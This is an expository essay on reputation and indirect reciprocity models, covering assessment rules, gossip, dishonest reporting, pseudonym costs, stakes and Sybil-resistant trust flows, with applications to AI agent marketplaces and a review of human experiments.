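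This assumption that everyone shares the same opinion of each agent is why mistaken verdicts do so little harm. Suppose an observer wrongly marks A as bad. Everyone now believes A is bad, so when C refuses to help A, everyone agrees the refusal was justified. C keeps its good name, and A regains its own the next time it helps a good recipient. But if only C believes A is bad, the others see C refuse a good agent, and they mark C as bad.

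A registry could give AI agents a shared opinion of one another by publishing a single reputation for each agent, provided that all agents consulted it and accepted its ratings. Agents that kept their own records or relied on rival registries would sometimes disagree about whether a refusal was justified. In simulations that Sigmund cites, even slight disagreement eventually made reputations under stern judging no more informative than coin tosses.

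## Private opinions and gossip

Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad, and updates it from what it sees. All agents can apply the same rule honestly and still end up refusing to cooperate with each other.

### One mistake among four agents

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, all use stern judging, under which a donor is good only if it helps a good recipient or refuses to help a bad one. They all think well of each other, except that A misread one of B's actions and believes B is bad. Nobody makes another mistake.

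1. C helps B. B, C and D see one good agent help another. A sees C help a bad agent, so it marks C as bad.
2. A refuses B, which A considers right. B, C and D see A refuse a good agent, so they mark A as bad.
3. D refuses A. B, C and D approve. A, which still considers itself good, marks D as bad.

A now believes that the other three are bad, and they believe the same of A. Nothing they do can change this, because every action confirms what the observers already believe. When A refuses to help one of the three, they see A refuse a good agent. When they help each other, A sees them help bad agents, and when they refuse A, A sees them refuse a good one. A is the donor or the recipient in six of the twelve possible pairings, so half of all requests for help now fail, although there are no defectors.

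The outcome depends on the order of events. If B had first helped D, whom A still trusted, A would have corrected its opinion of B, ending the disagreement. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) proved that under stern judging, a single disagreement among N agents leads to a permanent split with probability 1/N, which is 1/4 in this example and 1/50 among fifty agents.

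A large population therefore usually recovers from one mistake if no others follow. But by their formula, fifty agents need about 175 meetings on average to recover, and in practice observers would make new mistakes in the meantime.

### The leading eight without a shared opinion

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents with b = 5 and c = 1. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor had done, and every other agent learned it with probability 90%. Each agent that learned of an act independently misread it 5% of the time, averaging more than two mistakes per meeting. Each agent used one of three strategies: a given leading-eight rule, always helping or always refusing. Agents tended to copy others that earned more, and occasionally one switched to a random strategy.

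The three verdicts on which the leading eight differ hardly matter under public assessment, but here they made a large difference:

| Rule | Good agent helps bad one | Bad agent helps bad one | Bad agent refuses bad one | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| Consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| Simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
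| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| Staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| Judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

Under four of the rules, a bad agent can become good by refusing to cooperate with another bad agent, so defectors gain good reputations by refusing each other. When defectors made up a third of the population, agents using these rules considered between 31% and 50% of them good. Once defectors had taken over, discriminators almost never came back.

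The 50% for judging is misleading, because agents using it came to consider everyone bad and refused to help anyone, just as defectors do. Under L1 and staying, the population cycled from discriminators to unconditional helpers to defectors and back, as it did under image scoring.

Only consistent standing did well against both competitors, but its average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Populations using it always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that further errors accumulate. When every agent observed every meeting and all used consistent standing, cooperation still fell below 70% once observers misread more than 5% of acts. By Murase and Hilbe's formula, given earlier, a 5% rate of undeserved bad verdicts would reduce cooperation by only about 5% if all agents shared the same opinions.

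The 89% figure is probably optimistic because these simulations gave agents few alternative strategies. Hilbe and colleagues also found that a rule differing from consistent standing in a single entry may be able to invade it.

### Making one observation count for less

A's mistake did so much damage because a single misread act turned B from good to bad. If A had kept a score for B from −5 to +5, the same mistake might have lowered it from 5 to 4, and A would have kept helping B. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar graded scores to keep cooperation stable.

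However, graded scores can make cooperation harder to sustain. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which lets both reputation and help vary continuously, shows that if reputations respond only weakly to what observers see, helping must have a higher benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation to remain stable. Scores that change slowly protect honest agents from mistakes, but they also let cheats keep good reputations for longer.

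Observers can also look at more than one act before they judge. Joshua Plotkin's research group at the University of Pennsylvania calls one such method "look twice, forgive once". According to Lab Manager, the group showed mathematically that considering several acts and forgiving some bad ones is enough to sustain cooperation.

Suppose an observer looks at two random acts and rejects an agent only if both seem bad. The observer then rejects an honest agent only by misjudging both acts. At an error rate of 2% per act, this happens once in 2,500 judgements, compared with once in 50 if the observer looks at only one act. The observer still rejects a defector that always refuses to help nearly every time.

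An agent that cheats occasionally does better than an honest one. If it refuses good recipients a share s of the time, both acts are bad with probability s². With b = 5 and c = 1, it saves s per turn and loses 5s² in help, so it comes out ahead as long as s is below 20%. Its advantage peaks at s = 10%, but is then only 0.05 per turn. The method allows a little cheating but makes wrongful refusals far less common.

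### How much gossip restores agreement

Gossip, or reports about conduct that the listener did not see, can restore agreement between opinions. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip a population needs. In their model, each agent forms an opinion of every other agent by observing a single action by that agent towards a randomly chosen recipient. The agents then gossip for a period, and the two stages alternate until reputations settle.

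Gossip takes one of two forms. In the first, each agent repeatedly picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of a third agent. After T rounds among N agents, the chance that two agents disagree is multiplied by e^(−T/N). In the second, each agent consults a single source with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own opinion. Two agents can disagree unless both consulted the source, so the chance of disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q². Every amount of peer gossip has exactly the same effect as some value of Q.

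Without gossip, populations using stern judging always end up with defectors only, however large b is. For b = 5, c = 1 and 2% rates of failed help and of misjudgement, the model gives these results in a population of discriminators:

| Peers consulted about each agent (population of 100) | Equivalent chance of using the shared source | Favourable opinions of discriminators | Favourable opinions of a rare defector |
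|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 34% | 56% | 44% |
| 40 | 57% | 70% | 30% |
| 100 | 80% | 90% | 12% |
| no limit | 100% | 96% | 6% |

In the first row, reputations contain no information, so a defector gets as much help as anyone and gives none. Twelve rounds of gossip are just enough to keep defectors out. At that point a discriminator and a defector both earn about 2.2, because the help a discriminator gives offsets the extra help it gets. Cooperation is then stable, but agents still refuse nearly half of all requests, and reaching near-full cooperation takes far more gossip.

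The number of rounds needed also grows with the population, because the effect of gossip depends on T/N. Among 10,000 agents, each would have to ask nearly 1,200 peers about every other agent between observations, whereas consulting a shared source a third of the time is enough at any population size. AI agents in a large market would therefore have a strong reason to use a common source. More gossip is needed when help is worth less. With b = 2, 100 agents need 34 rounds instead of 12.

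Murase and Hilbe derive the same minimum in a different way in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024). Both derivations assume that agents pick peers at random from the whole population. *Gossip Agents* (2026) instead models how opinions spread over a changing network.

Gossip creates agreement without making opinions more accurate. If agents pass on reports faithfully, gossip doesn't change the average opinion of each agent. Because agents copy each other, ten matching reports may all come from one witness. After 100 rounds of gossip among 100 agents, two randomly chosen opinions have a 63% chance of tracing back to the same witness.

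### A panel that publishes its verdicts

A population can also appoint a few observers and rely on their joint verdict. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) compares strict panels, which call an agent good only if every member does, with tolerant panels, which need only one favourable member. Its simulations used populations of 50 and the payoffs and error rates in the table above.

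Two observers usually produced as much cooperation as a larger panel could. Strict panels worked best under simple standing and stern judging, and tolerant panels under image scoring and shunning. Image scoring and shunning penalise deserved refusals, but a tolerant panel can offset this because a second observer may have seen the same discriminator help somebody else. With a tolerant panel of at least two, even shunning produced as much cooperation as stern judging.

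This is more encouraging than the earlier results on image scoring and shunning, where a single observer determined each reputation. The right amount of leniency also depends on the assessment rule. Under stern judging, tolerant panels produced less cooperation than strict ones, though still more than private assessment did.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let agents choose between their own judgements and the panel's. Agents that followed the panel avoided disagreements and earned more, so the practice spread by imitation.

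### What a liar gains

The discussion so far has assumed that gossip is honest. In the donation game, a rival loses 5 each time a donor believes a smear and refuses to help, but the liar receives none of this. The liar gains only because selection depends on relative payoffs. The donor is better off by 1, so each wrongful refusal lowers the population's total payoff by 4. This raises the liar's payoff relative to the average by 0.4 in a group of ten and by 0.004 in a group of a thousand. A liar has more to gain when a few sellers compete for the same customers, because the victim's customers may go to the liar.

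Falsely praising an ally is profitable if the liar shares in the ally's earnings. In *Nasty and Noble Notes*, an experiment with people, a participant whose payoff was tied to another's could gain €6 instead of nothing by falsely reporting that the other had cooperated. Two AI agents working for the same principal have a similar incentive.

A third lie works only under rules that excuse refusals. A donor can refuse to help B and claim that B is bad. If others believe the claim, the donor saves 1 and keeps its good reputation, however large the population is. Radzvilavicius and colleagues raise this problem with a different remedy, in which observers judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Under that remedy, B, C and D in the four-agent example would have accepted A's refusal, because A sincerely believed B was bad. But a dishonest donor could claim to think badly of everyone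 it does not want to help.

Honest reporting can be stable if liars are caught often enough. Suppose an exposed liar loses its good reputation, which is worth 5, until it next acts as a donor. A false excuse saves 1, so lying this way loses on average only if observers expose more than 20% of such lies. False praise that saves an ally's reputation is worth up to 5 to a liar that shares all the ally's earnings. In that case, exposing every lie would only cancel the gain, so the penalty must be larger or last longer.

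Published models of dishonest gossip are mostly discouraging. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, cooperation collapses once agents can deceive strategically. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* finds a small benefit from gossip, and only if gossipers mean to help the group and group members are already inclined to cooperate. Gossipers with different motives earned similar payoffs in mixed populations, so selection might not preserve the helpful ones.

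Kawakatsu and colleagues found that some distortion in gossip can help. Random transmission errors increase the amount of gossip a population needs, but a consistent tendency to report bad agents as good reduces it. Under stern judging, even a strong tendency to report good agents as bad can help if gossip is very noisy, because agents that agree another agent is bad accept each other's refusals to cooperate with it. The model applies the same bias to every target, so it does not cover liars who choose whom to smear.

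### How listeners can filter reports

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* suggests that agents could ignore reports from defectors, but does not test this. The proposal has a weakness under private assessment. After the split in the four-agent example, A believes all the others are bad, so it would ignore the only reports that could correct its mistake.

Listeners could instead consider the reporter's interests. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, people took conflict between the teller and the target as a sign that gossip might be false. Listeners could also insist on a named source, because lying is easier for someone who can attribute a claim to an unknown third person, as *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* points out. But naming reporters exposes them, and *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes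 gossip as a low-effort way to punish free riders that becomes risky when the target finds out who spread it.

Comparing several reports also helps if they are independent. If one report in ten is false, a majority of three independent reports is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three repeat the same witness's account, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. A listener therefore needs to know who originally saw the act, as well as how many agents have passed the story on.

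### Who pays for reporting

Reporting takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to other agents. An agent that listens but never reports saves that effort and learns just as much, so selection should favour it. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* cites a model by Suzuki and Kimura in which reputation systems could not evolve if building reputations took any effort at all.

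Pan, Hsiao and colleagues argue in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* that gossipers benefit because others treat them better. In their simulation, two agents meet and each decides whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. An agent's strategy determines whether it gossips and how it treats its partners. One type, the opportunist, cooperates only with gossipers, because only they will tell others what it did.

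*Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that on average over 30 runs, 90% of agents ended up gossiping and 78% cooperated. The most common type, at 57%, cooperated only with partners it believed it could not easily exploit, while opportunists made up 18%.

When the researchers removed the special treatment of gossipers, gossip no longer spread, even though it still carried useful information. Gossip therefore depended on opportunists rewarding gossipers. For AI agents, the same incentive would require partners to know which agents file reports and to treat them better for it. Otherwise, someone else would have to pay for reports, or software would have to record transactions automatically.

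### One record or many

A central record keeps agents' opinions of one another consistent, but whoever controls it can damage or clear any agent's reputation. On a panel of two, one corrupt member can blacklist anybody if both members must approve, or clear anybody if one approval is enough. A panel of three that decides by majority can withstand one corrupt member, but not two. With private records, no single party has that control, but the records quickly diverge in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues.

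Agents can also combine private and public reputations. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the balance between the two as itself a determinant of cooperation. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, when agents consult the shared source 80% of the time, 90% of observers regard discriminators as good. But a false entry in that source would also reach 80% of agents.

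Their source is a different, randomly chosen agent in each period of gossip, so a single liar among 100 agents would be the source only 1% of the time. A registry with a permanent operator lacks this protection, and gossip doesn't guarantee it either. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* notes that agents at the centre of a network have more channels for passing on information and may have more influence over others. If imitation also draws agents towards whichever source currently works best, as in the panel model, most of them may come to depend on a single operator before its honesty has been tested.

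## Models of discarded and multiplied identities

Suppose agents can take a new name at any time and discriminators help strangers, as they did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. A defector that changes its name each time it refuses to help always looks like a stranger, so everyone helps it, and it earns more than an honest discriminator however large the benefit of help, b, is.

Discriminators could instead treat every stranger as bad until it has helped someone. A defector then receives no help under any name. But an honest newcomer is a recipient once, on average, before its first turn as donor, so it misses one act of help. With b = 5 and c = 1, the population forgoes a net benefit of 4 for each honest agent that joins.

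### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a community can avoid this kind of loss. In their model, newcomers replace a share α of the players after each round. Players meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see every name's full history, but players can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

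If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a player can defect, gain 1, and take a new name so that others will cooperate with it again.

If everyone responded to a single defection by defecting forever, a new name would not protect the defector, but one mistake would also end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick expect that somebody would topple such a system for fun. Shorter punishments don't solve the problem in a large population, because mistakes would keep triggering them. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no mistakes.

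Their solution is to impose dues on newcomers. In some rounds, chosen by a public random signal, veterans defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. When α = 0.1, 90% of players are veterans. In a round with dues, a cheat who has returned under a new name loses 2 against a veteran, getting −1 instead of 1, and loses 1 against a newcomer, getting 1 where a veteran would get 2. The average loss is 1.9, or 1.71 after allowing for the cheat's 10% chance of leaving before the next round. Cheating gains 1, so to deter it, veterans must impose dues in at least 1/1.71, or 58%, of rounds.

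The average payoff is then 0.947 per round instead of 1. Ignoring mistakes, the general formula is 1 − α/(2 − α), so the loss grows with turnover and reaches 11% at α = 0.2. If more than about 38% of players left each round, a cheat would lose less than it gained, even if veterans collected dues every time.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which newcomers accept defection by veterans as dues. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and return as a newcomer. Transferring payoff from newcomers to veterans creates this gap with the smallest total loss. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, which creates a gap of 3 and reduces the total payoff by 1. Limiting newcomers to low stakes would reduce their payoffs without raising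 those of veterans. The community also can't reserve dues for rounds that follow a defection, because mistakes cause defections in nearly every round and one deliberate defection hardly changes their number.

### How long a newcomer must wait

Dues are low in this game because the gain from cheating is only as large as the payoff from one round of cooperation. Suppose instead that an honest agent earns 4 a round, cheating once brings 20, and a newcomer earns nothing for its first k rounds. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff one round away counts for 90% of the same payoff now, for instance because the agent has a 10% chance of leaving after each round.

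An agent that stays honest expects 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. An agent that cheats now and is honest afterwards gets 20, then nothing for k rounds, then 4 a round again, which comes to

20 + 0.9^(k+1) × 40.

This is 41.3 for k = 5 and 39.1 for k = 6, so newcomers must wait six rounds. Cheating again after every wait isn't worthwhile either, since it yields only 38.3 in total.

The wait hurts honest newcomers too. At a discount factor of 0.9 their expected income falls from 40 to 21.3, and nobody receives the difference. The result depends heavily on how much agents value the future:

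| Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Rounds a newcomer must wait | Share of that value an honest newcomer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | no number is enough | – |
| 0.85 | 26.7 | 8 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 80 | 5 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 5 | 95% |

At 0.8, an agent can expect to earn no more from staying honest than it would gain by cheating once, so even permanent exclusion wouldn't deter it. A waiting period is therefore least effective against agents that expect to be switched off soon, and it also harms the honest ones among them the most.

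### Entry fees and once-only names

A fee for each new name can replace the wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fee must be at least 17.8, because a cheater gains 16 now and pays the fee one round later. An honest newcomer loses about as much as it would by waiting, but somebody receives the money. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the fees among existing players, so that an average player eventually gets its own fee back. But then some players would stay only to collect fees, and players who expect to leave early would not recover what they paid.

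If the fees go elsewhere, they keep some players out. Suppose some agents do ten times as much business as the others, earning 40 a round honestly and 200 by cheating. A fee of 178 would deter them, but a small agent can expect to earn only 40 in total, so it won't join. Any fee low enough for small agents to join is too low to stop the large ones from cheating.

Friedman and Resnick prefer names that are free but irreplaceable. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name per "arena", such as a marketplace. Ordinary names remain available, but players defect against anyone who uses one. An honest newcomer with an irreplaceable name gets full trust immediately, and the only remaining losses come from mistakes. If players make mistakes 1% of the time, the average payoff is at least 0.98.

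The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography, called a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper. A player writes her chosen name on a letter, puts it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can then show to others as proof. The intermediary knows only that she has a name, though it could guess which one if she started using it at once.

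The scheme requires real identities, and a cheat can still obtain extra names by borrowing other people's. One principal can start any number of AI agents, so an intermediary would have to limit names per principal rather than per agent.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the donation game, refusing to help saves the donor 1 whatever its reputation, so a more valuable reputation can only strengthen the case for helping. In a market, customers entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, so it can steal more from them. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds a model around this difference and applies it mainly to markets for AI agents.

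The model splits reputation into a level, which is how well customers rate the agent, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1, and the agent's volume of business rises with each. In the numerical work, volume is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum volume.

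Each round, the agent either works honestly and earns a fee on its volume, or cheats by taking a share of that volume for itself. If it cheats, it pays a reset cost and starts again with a poor reputation. In the baseline, the fee is 6% of the volume, and a cheating agent can take 70%.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the reset cost is 5, and reputations change so slowly that a new identity earns almost nothing.

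| Volume of business | Value of staying honest | Gain from cheating, after reset cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 9 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 | 65 |

A better reputation raises the value of staying honest from 12 to 60, but it raises the gain from cheating even more, so agents cheat if their volume is above 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values in the middle column double, so no agent cheats, and those with the best reputations have the most reason to stay honest.

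Gatta and colleagues derived that, when reputations change very slowly, temptation rises with reputation if the share a cheat can take exceeds the fee divided by one minus the discount factor. Here that threshold is 60% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 120% at 0.95. When they solved the full model numerically with faster changes, temptation rose with reputation in some states and fell in others.

Their customers don't foresee this and keep sending more business to better-rated agents, including those that would profit from cheating. In the example, customers who understood the incentives would never entrust more than 50 to one agent, and a marketplace could impose the same cap.

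A cheat may also do better by keeping its name. If a registry averages all ratings, one fraud after a thousand good deals barely lowers the score. Gatta and colleagues show that, for the same expected future income, cheating is more attractive when the agent keeps part of its record than when it must start again. In their numerical solutions, forcing cheats to restart generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was worthwhile. While new names are free, a registry can't use ratings to punish a cheat more harshly than a restart would, because an agent whose record is worse than a blank one will take a new name.

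### What a stake changes

A stake is money that an agent deposits in advance and forfeits on proven misconduct. Unlike an entry fee, honest agents get it back, and in Gatta and colleagues' model it grows with the agent's volume, so it doesn't have the problem of one fee for large and small agents alike. But while the money is locked up, it can't earn anything elsewhere. For an agent with a volume of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a locking cost of 3% of the stake per round, this gives:

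| Stake | Gain from cheating, before reset cost | Honest income per round | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 6.0 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 5.7 | 57 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.4 | 54 |
| 30 | 40 | 5.1 | 51 |

Once the stake exceeds about 14% of volume, cheating is unprofitable at any volume, even without a reset cost. A 30% stake is also enough, but it costs honest agents 15% of their income.

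Each extra unit of stake reduces the payoff from cheating by 1 and the value of staying honest by 0.3. If locking money up cost more than 10% per round, the honest agent would lose more than the cheat. Gatta and colleagues found that a larger stake can then make cheating more tempting for high-volume agents. In their slow-change case, however, it doesn't turn any honest agent into a cheat if locking up the money costs less than the fee rate. They left out stakes large enough to consume the whole fee for later work.

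Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In a version of the model where agents never cheat, each chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort brings better ratings and more business later. A larger stake makes that later business less profitable, so agents put in the same effort or less. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should set the stake only as high as needed to prevent cheating.

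Forfeitable bonds also require someone to decide whether misconduct took place. Friedman and Resnick therefore preferred entry fees, which work without a central authority that players would have to trust.

### One party behind many names

Waiting periods, fees and stakes discourage agents from discarding their identities. They are less effective against a Sybil attack, in which one liar uses many identities, so a listener that compares several reports may be hearing only from that liar.

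Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible for one participant to pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One assumption is that all participants have similar resources. If a registry requires each new identity to solve a puzzle that takes a computer an hour, the owner of a thousand computers can register a thousand identities in that hour. Another assumption is that participants coordinate closely. Unless everyone solves the puzzles at the same time, the owner of a single computer can also register a thousand identities, one after another.

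Certification by a trusted authority is the only complete remedy, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for making sure each party gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. Friedman and Resnick's once-only names have the same problem.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a registry can't make its scores immune to fake praise if it calculates them with a symmetric reputation function. As the Berkeley computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if scores stay the same when the participants swap labels, so that only the pattern of ratings matters. An attacker can therefore create a fake counterpart for every agent in the market and have the fakes rate each other exactly as the originals do. The counterpart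 of the most trusted agent then gets the same score as the original.

### Measuring trust as a flow

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil attacks, including some that treat trust as a flow through a network. An agent's score under these functions depends on which agent is evaluating it. Each agent states how much it is willing to risk on each agent it knows, and the trust that A can place in a stranger is the largest amount that can flow from A to the stranger through the network within these limits.

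Suppose A, B and D are honest, and X is an attacker with 100 fake accounts:

| Link | Trust |
|---|---|
| A to B | 10 |
| B to D | 6 |
| B to X | 3 |
| X to each fake account, and back | 1,000 |

If a registry added up all incoming trust, D would score 6 and X would score 100,003. But A can send only 6 to D and 3 to X, since the smallest link on a route limits how much trust can flow along it. A can also send at most 3 to any of the fakes, because every route to them goes through the link from B to X. More fakes, or more trust among them, wouldn't raise this limit, so X would have to persuade B or another honest agent to trust it more.

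This limits A's risk on each account but not A's total risk, since A could lose 3 to one fake, then 3 to the next, and so on. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) found that reputation mechanisms can remain open to highly profitable Sybil attacks and proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

A system can close this gap by using up trust when somebody cheats. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol for payments between AI agents, building on Bazaar, an earlier design for online marketplaces. A payment reserves trust on every link along its route. Good feedback releases the trust, and bad feedback removes it permanently. If A pays 3 to a fake account and gets nothing, the link from B to X falls to 0, so neither X nor any fake account can reach A again under an old or a new name. The link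 from A to B falls to 7, which gives B a reason to be careful about whom it trusts.

Attackers could turn this against honest agents by buying from them and leaving false complaints. In AgentValve, a buyer gains the trust it needs for such an attack only by paying honest sellers and giving them good feedback, and each complaint uses up some of that trust. Zhang and colleagues also limit the length of routes. With a limit of four links, each unit of trust that attackers use up can destroy at most three units between honest agents.

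The mathematics doesn't limit how many honest agents an attacker can get to trust it. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that SybilGuard and SybilRank, two related defences that look for fake accounts in social networks, assume few links between honest and fake accounts. An AI agent that does honest work for many customers can earn many such links, then use them all to cheat. The protocol limits the losses to the trust the agent has earned, which may be large.

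An honest newcomer starts with no links, so nothing can flow to it. AgentValve lets a new provider buy its first link from one of a few agents that the designers assume are honest. The newcomer again pays an entry fee, and the market depends on those few agents being honest.

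## Experiments with people

In the models, discriminators look up a recipient's record and refuse everyone whose record is bad. Experiments with people show how far human donors do this, and whether they do it enough that people who help end up better off than if they had refused.

### Helping those who helped others

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) turned the image-scoring simulations into a game played for money. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that Swiss students played under pseudonyms in eight groups of about ten. Each student had six turns as donor over six rounds. After seeing all of the recipient's earlier choices, the donor could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had better records on average than those who got nothing.

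*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) repeated the experiment in London with sixty people, who could pay £0.50 to give somebody £2. Donors saw the recipient's last five decisions as a donor, and they again favoured people who had helped others. On average, the recipients they helped scored 0.9 points above the mean for their group and round, and those they refused scored 0.5 points below it.

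But the link was weak. Donors often refused people with high scores and helped people with low ones. Eight participants always gave, and three never did. When the researchers analysed individual decisions, they found a significant effect only after leaving out those eleven people and the first round. They also list nine earlier studies with the same basic design, all of which found that donors favour helpers, though five had authors from the original team.

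People also help when they know nothing about the recipient, which the models don't predict. In Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Helping gave the recipient $1.25. Donors who knew nothing about the recipient helped 75% of the time when it cost them $0.25 and 19% when it cost $0.75.

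Across all conditions, donors also helped more often if somebody had helped them in their last turn as recipient (71% of the time, compared with 33% if not). This effect, called upstream reciprocity, was about as large as that of the recipient's record. Donors helped 71% of recipients who had given in their last turn as donor and 37% of those who had refused.

### Ignoring the reason for a refusal

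In theory, standing sustains cooperation better than image scoring. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested which of the two rules people apply. Each of its 23 groups had six participants plus one player secretly instructed to refuse every request. Under both rules, donors should refuse this player, but doing so lowers a donor's reputation only under image scoring.

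Participants penalised donors who refused to help a defector almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, because they compensated by refusing other people less often. Giving some groups more information about the recipients' own past partners had no obvious effect.

Bolton and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. In some of their sessions, donors knew the recipient's last act and also whether the person the recipient had then faced was a helper or a refuser, judged by that person's own last act. Donors helped at these rates:

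| Recipient's last act as donor | Helping costs $0.25 | Helping costs $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 91% | 66% |
| Helped a refuser | 80% | 49% |
| Refused a refuser | 75% | 32% |
| Refused a helper | 50% | 29% |

Standing predicts similar figures in the first three rows, while image scoring predicts similar figures in the last two. The results look closer to standing at the low cost and closer to image scoring at the high cost. But the difference between the last two rows isn't statistically significant at either cost, so the experiment doesn't establish that people excuse justified refusals. Milinski counts the experiment as agreeing with his own result, while *Cooperation through Image Scoring* counts it as evidence for standing.

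Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information, because not knowing about one refusal in a chain can make the latest one impossible to judge. A running total is more robust, since a score of +15 stays good even if a few acts go unseen.

This can't directly explain the 2001 result, because participants in that experiment watched every interaction. Milinski suggests instead that people came to prefer scoring because standing failed so often in the human past, but this idea is hard to test. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* cites a simpler explanation from Okada and colleagues, who found that people deciding whether to help use only some of the information they have.

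If a registry of AI agents has human users, publishing the facts behind each refusal may therefore not be enough. The registry might do better to apply the assessment rule itself and leave justified refusals out of the score that users see.

### Whether helping paid

Generous participants did not earn more in the Swiss experiment or the London replication. In London, those who gave most often tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.52). This was partly luck, because the computer assigned roles at random and anyone with more turns as donor had fewer as recipient. But participants with higher final scores didn't earn more either. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* attributes this to the length of the game, since twelve rounds left little time for good records to bring rewards.

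In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, donors saw only the recipient's last act, and participants mostly alternated between the two roles, so an act of help could earn at most one reward. Helping was profitable only if it raised the chance of receiving help by more than c/b, which is 20 percentage points at the low cost and 60 at the high cost.

When donors knew only the recipient's last act, helping raised a person's chance of being helped by 11 points at the low cost and 13 at the high cost, too little to pay off at either. When donors also knew whom the recipient had faced, helping a helper raised that chance by 41 points at the low cost, which was enough to pay off, and by 37 at the high cost, which wasn't. The comparison is rough because these are averages over all rounds, and people helped less towards the end. Consistent with this, Bolton and colleagues estimated that each additional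 gift lowered the giver's earnings by about 9 cents across all conditions, compared with 50 cents if nobody had returned anything.

This gap arose because the condition q > c/b assumes that a donor who knows of a refusal will always refuse in turn, but donors in the experiment helped between 29% and 75% of known refusers. A longer game would not have closed the gap, because the record held only one act.

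The same leniency meant that donors lost little money by punishing. When the cost of helping was high, refusing a refuser saved $0.75 and lowered the chance of being helped from 49% to 32%, an expected loss of $0.21. When the cost was low, it saved $0.25 and lost about $0.06. Donors who refused refusers therefore saved more than they lost, even though others became less likely to help them.

Selection that copied the highest-earning students would have favoured discriminators in only one of the conditions with information, the one where helping cost little and donors knew both acts. In the others, refusing everybody earned more than discriminating.

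### Names that carry over

People help more when they expect others to find out, even if helping doesn't always benefit them. Milinski's review describes an experiment in which twenty groups of six played a public goods game, where each member can pay into a pool that benefits the whole group. Every participant had two pseudonyms. One appeared only in the public goods game, while the other also appeared in a donation game, where other players could reward them or refuse to. Participants contributed much more to the pool under the pseudonym used in both games.

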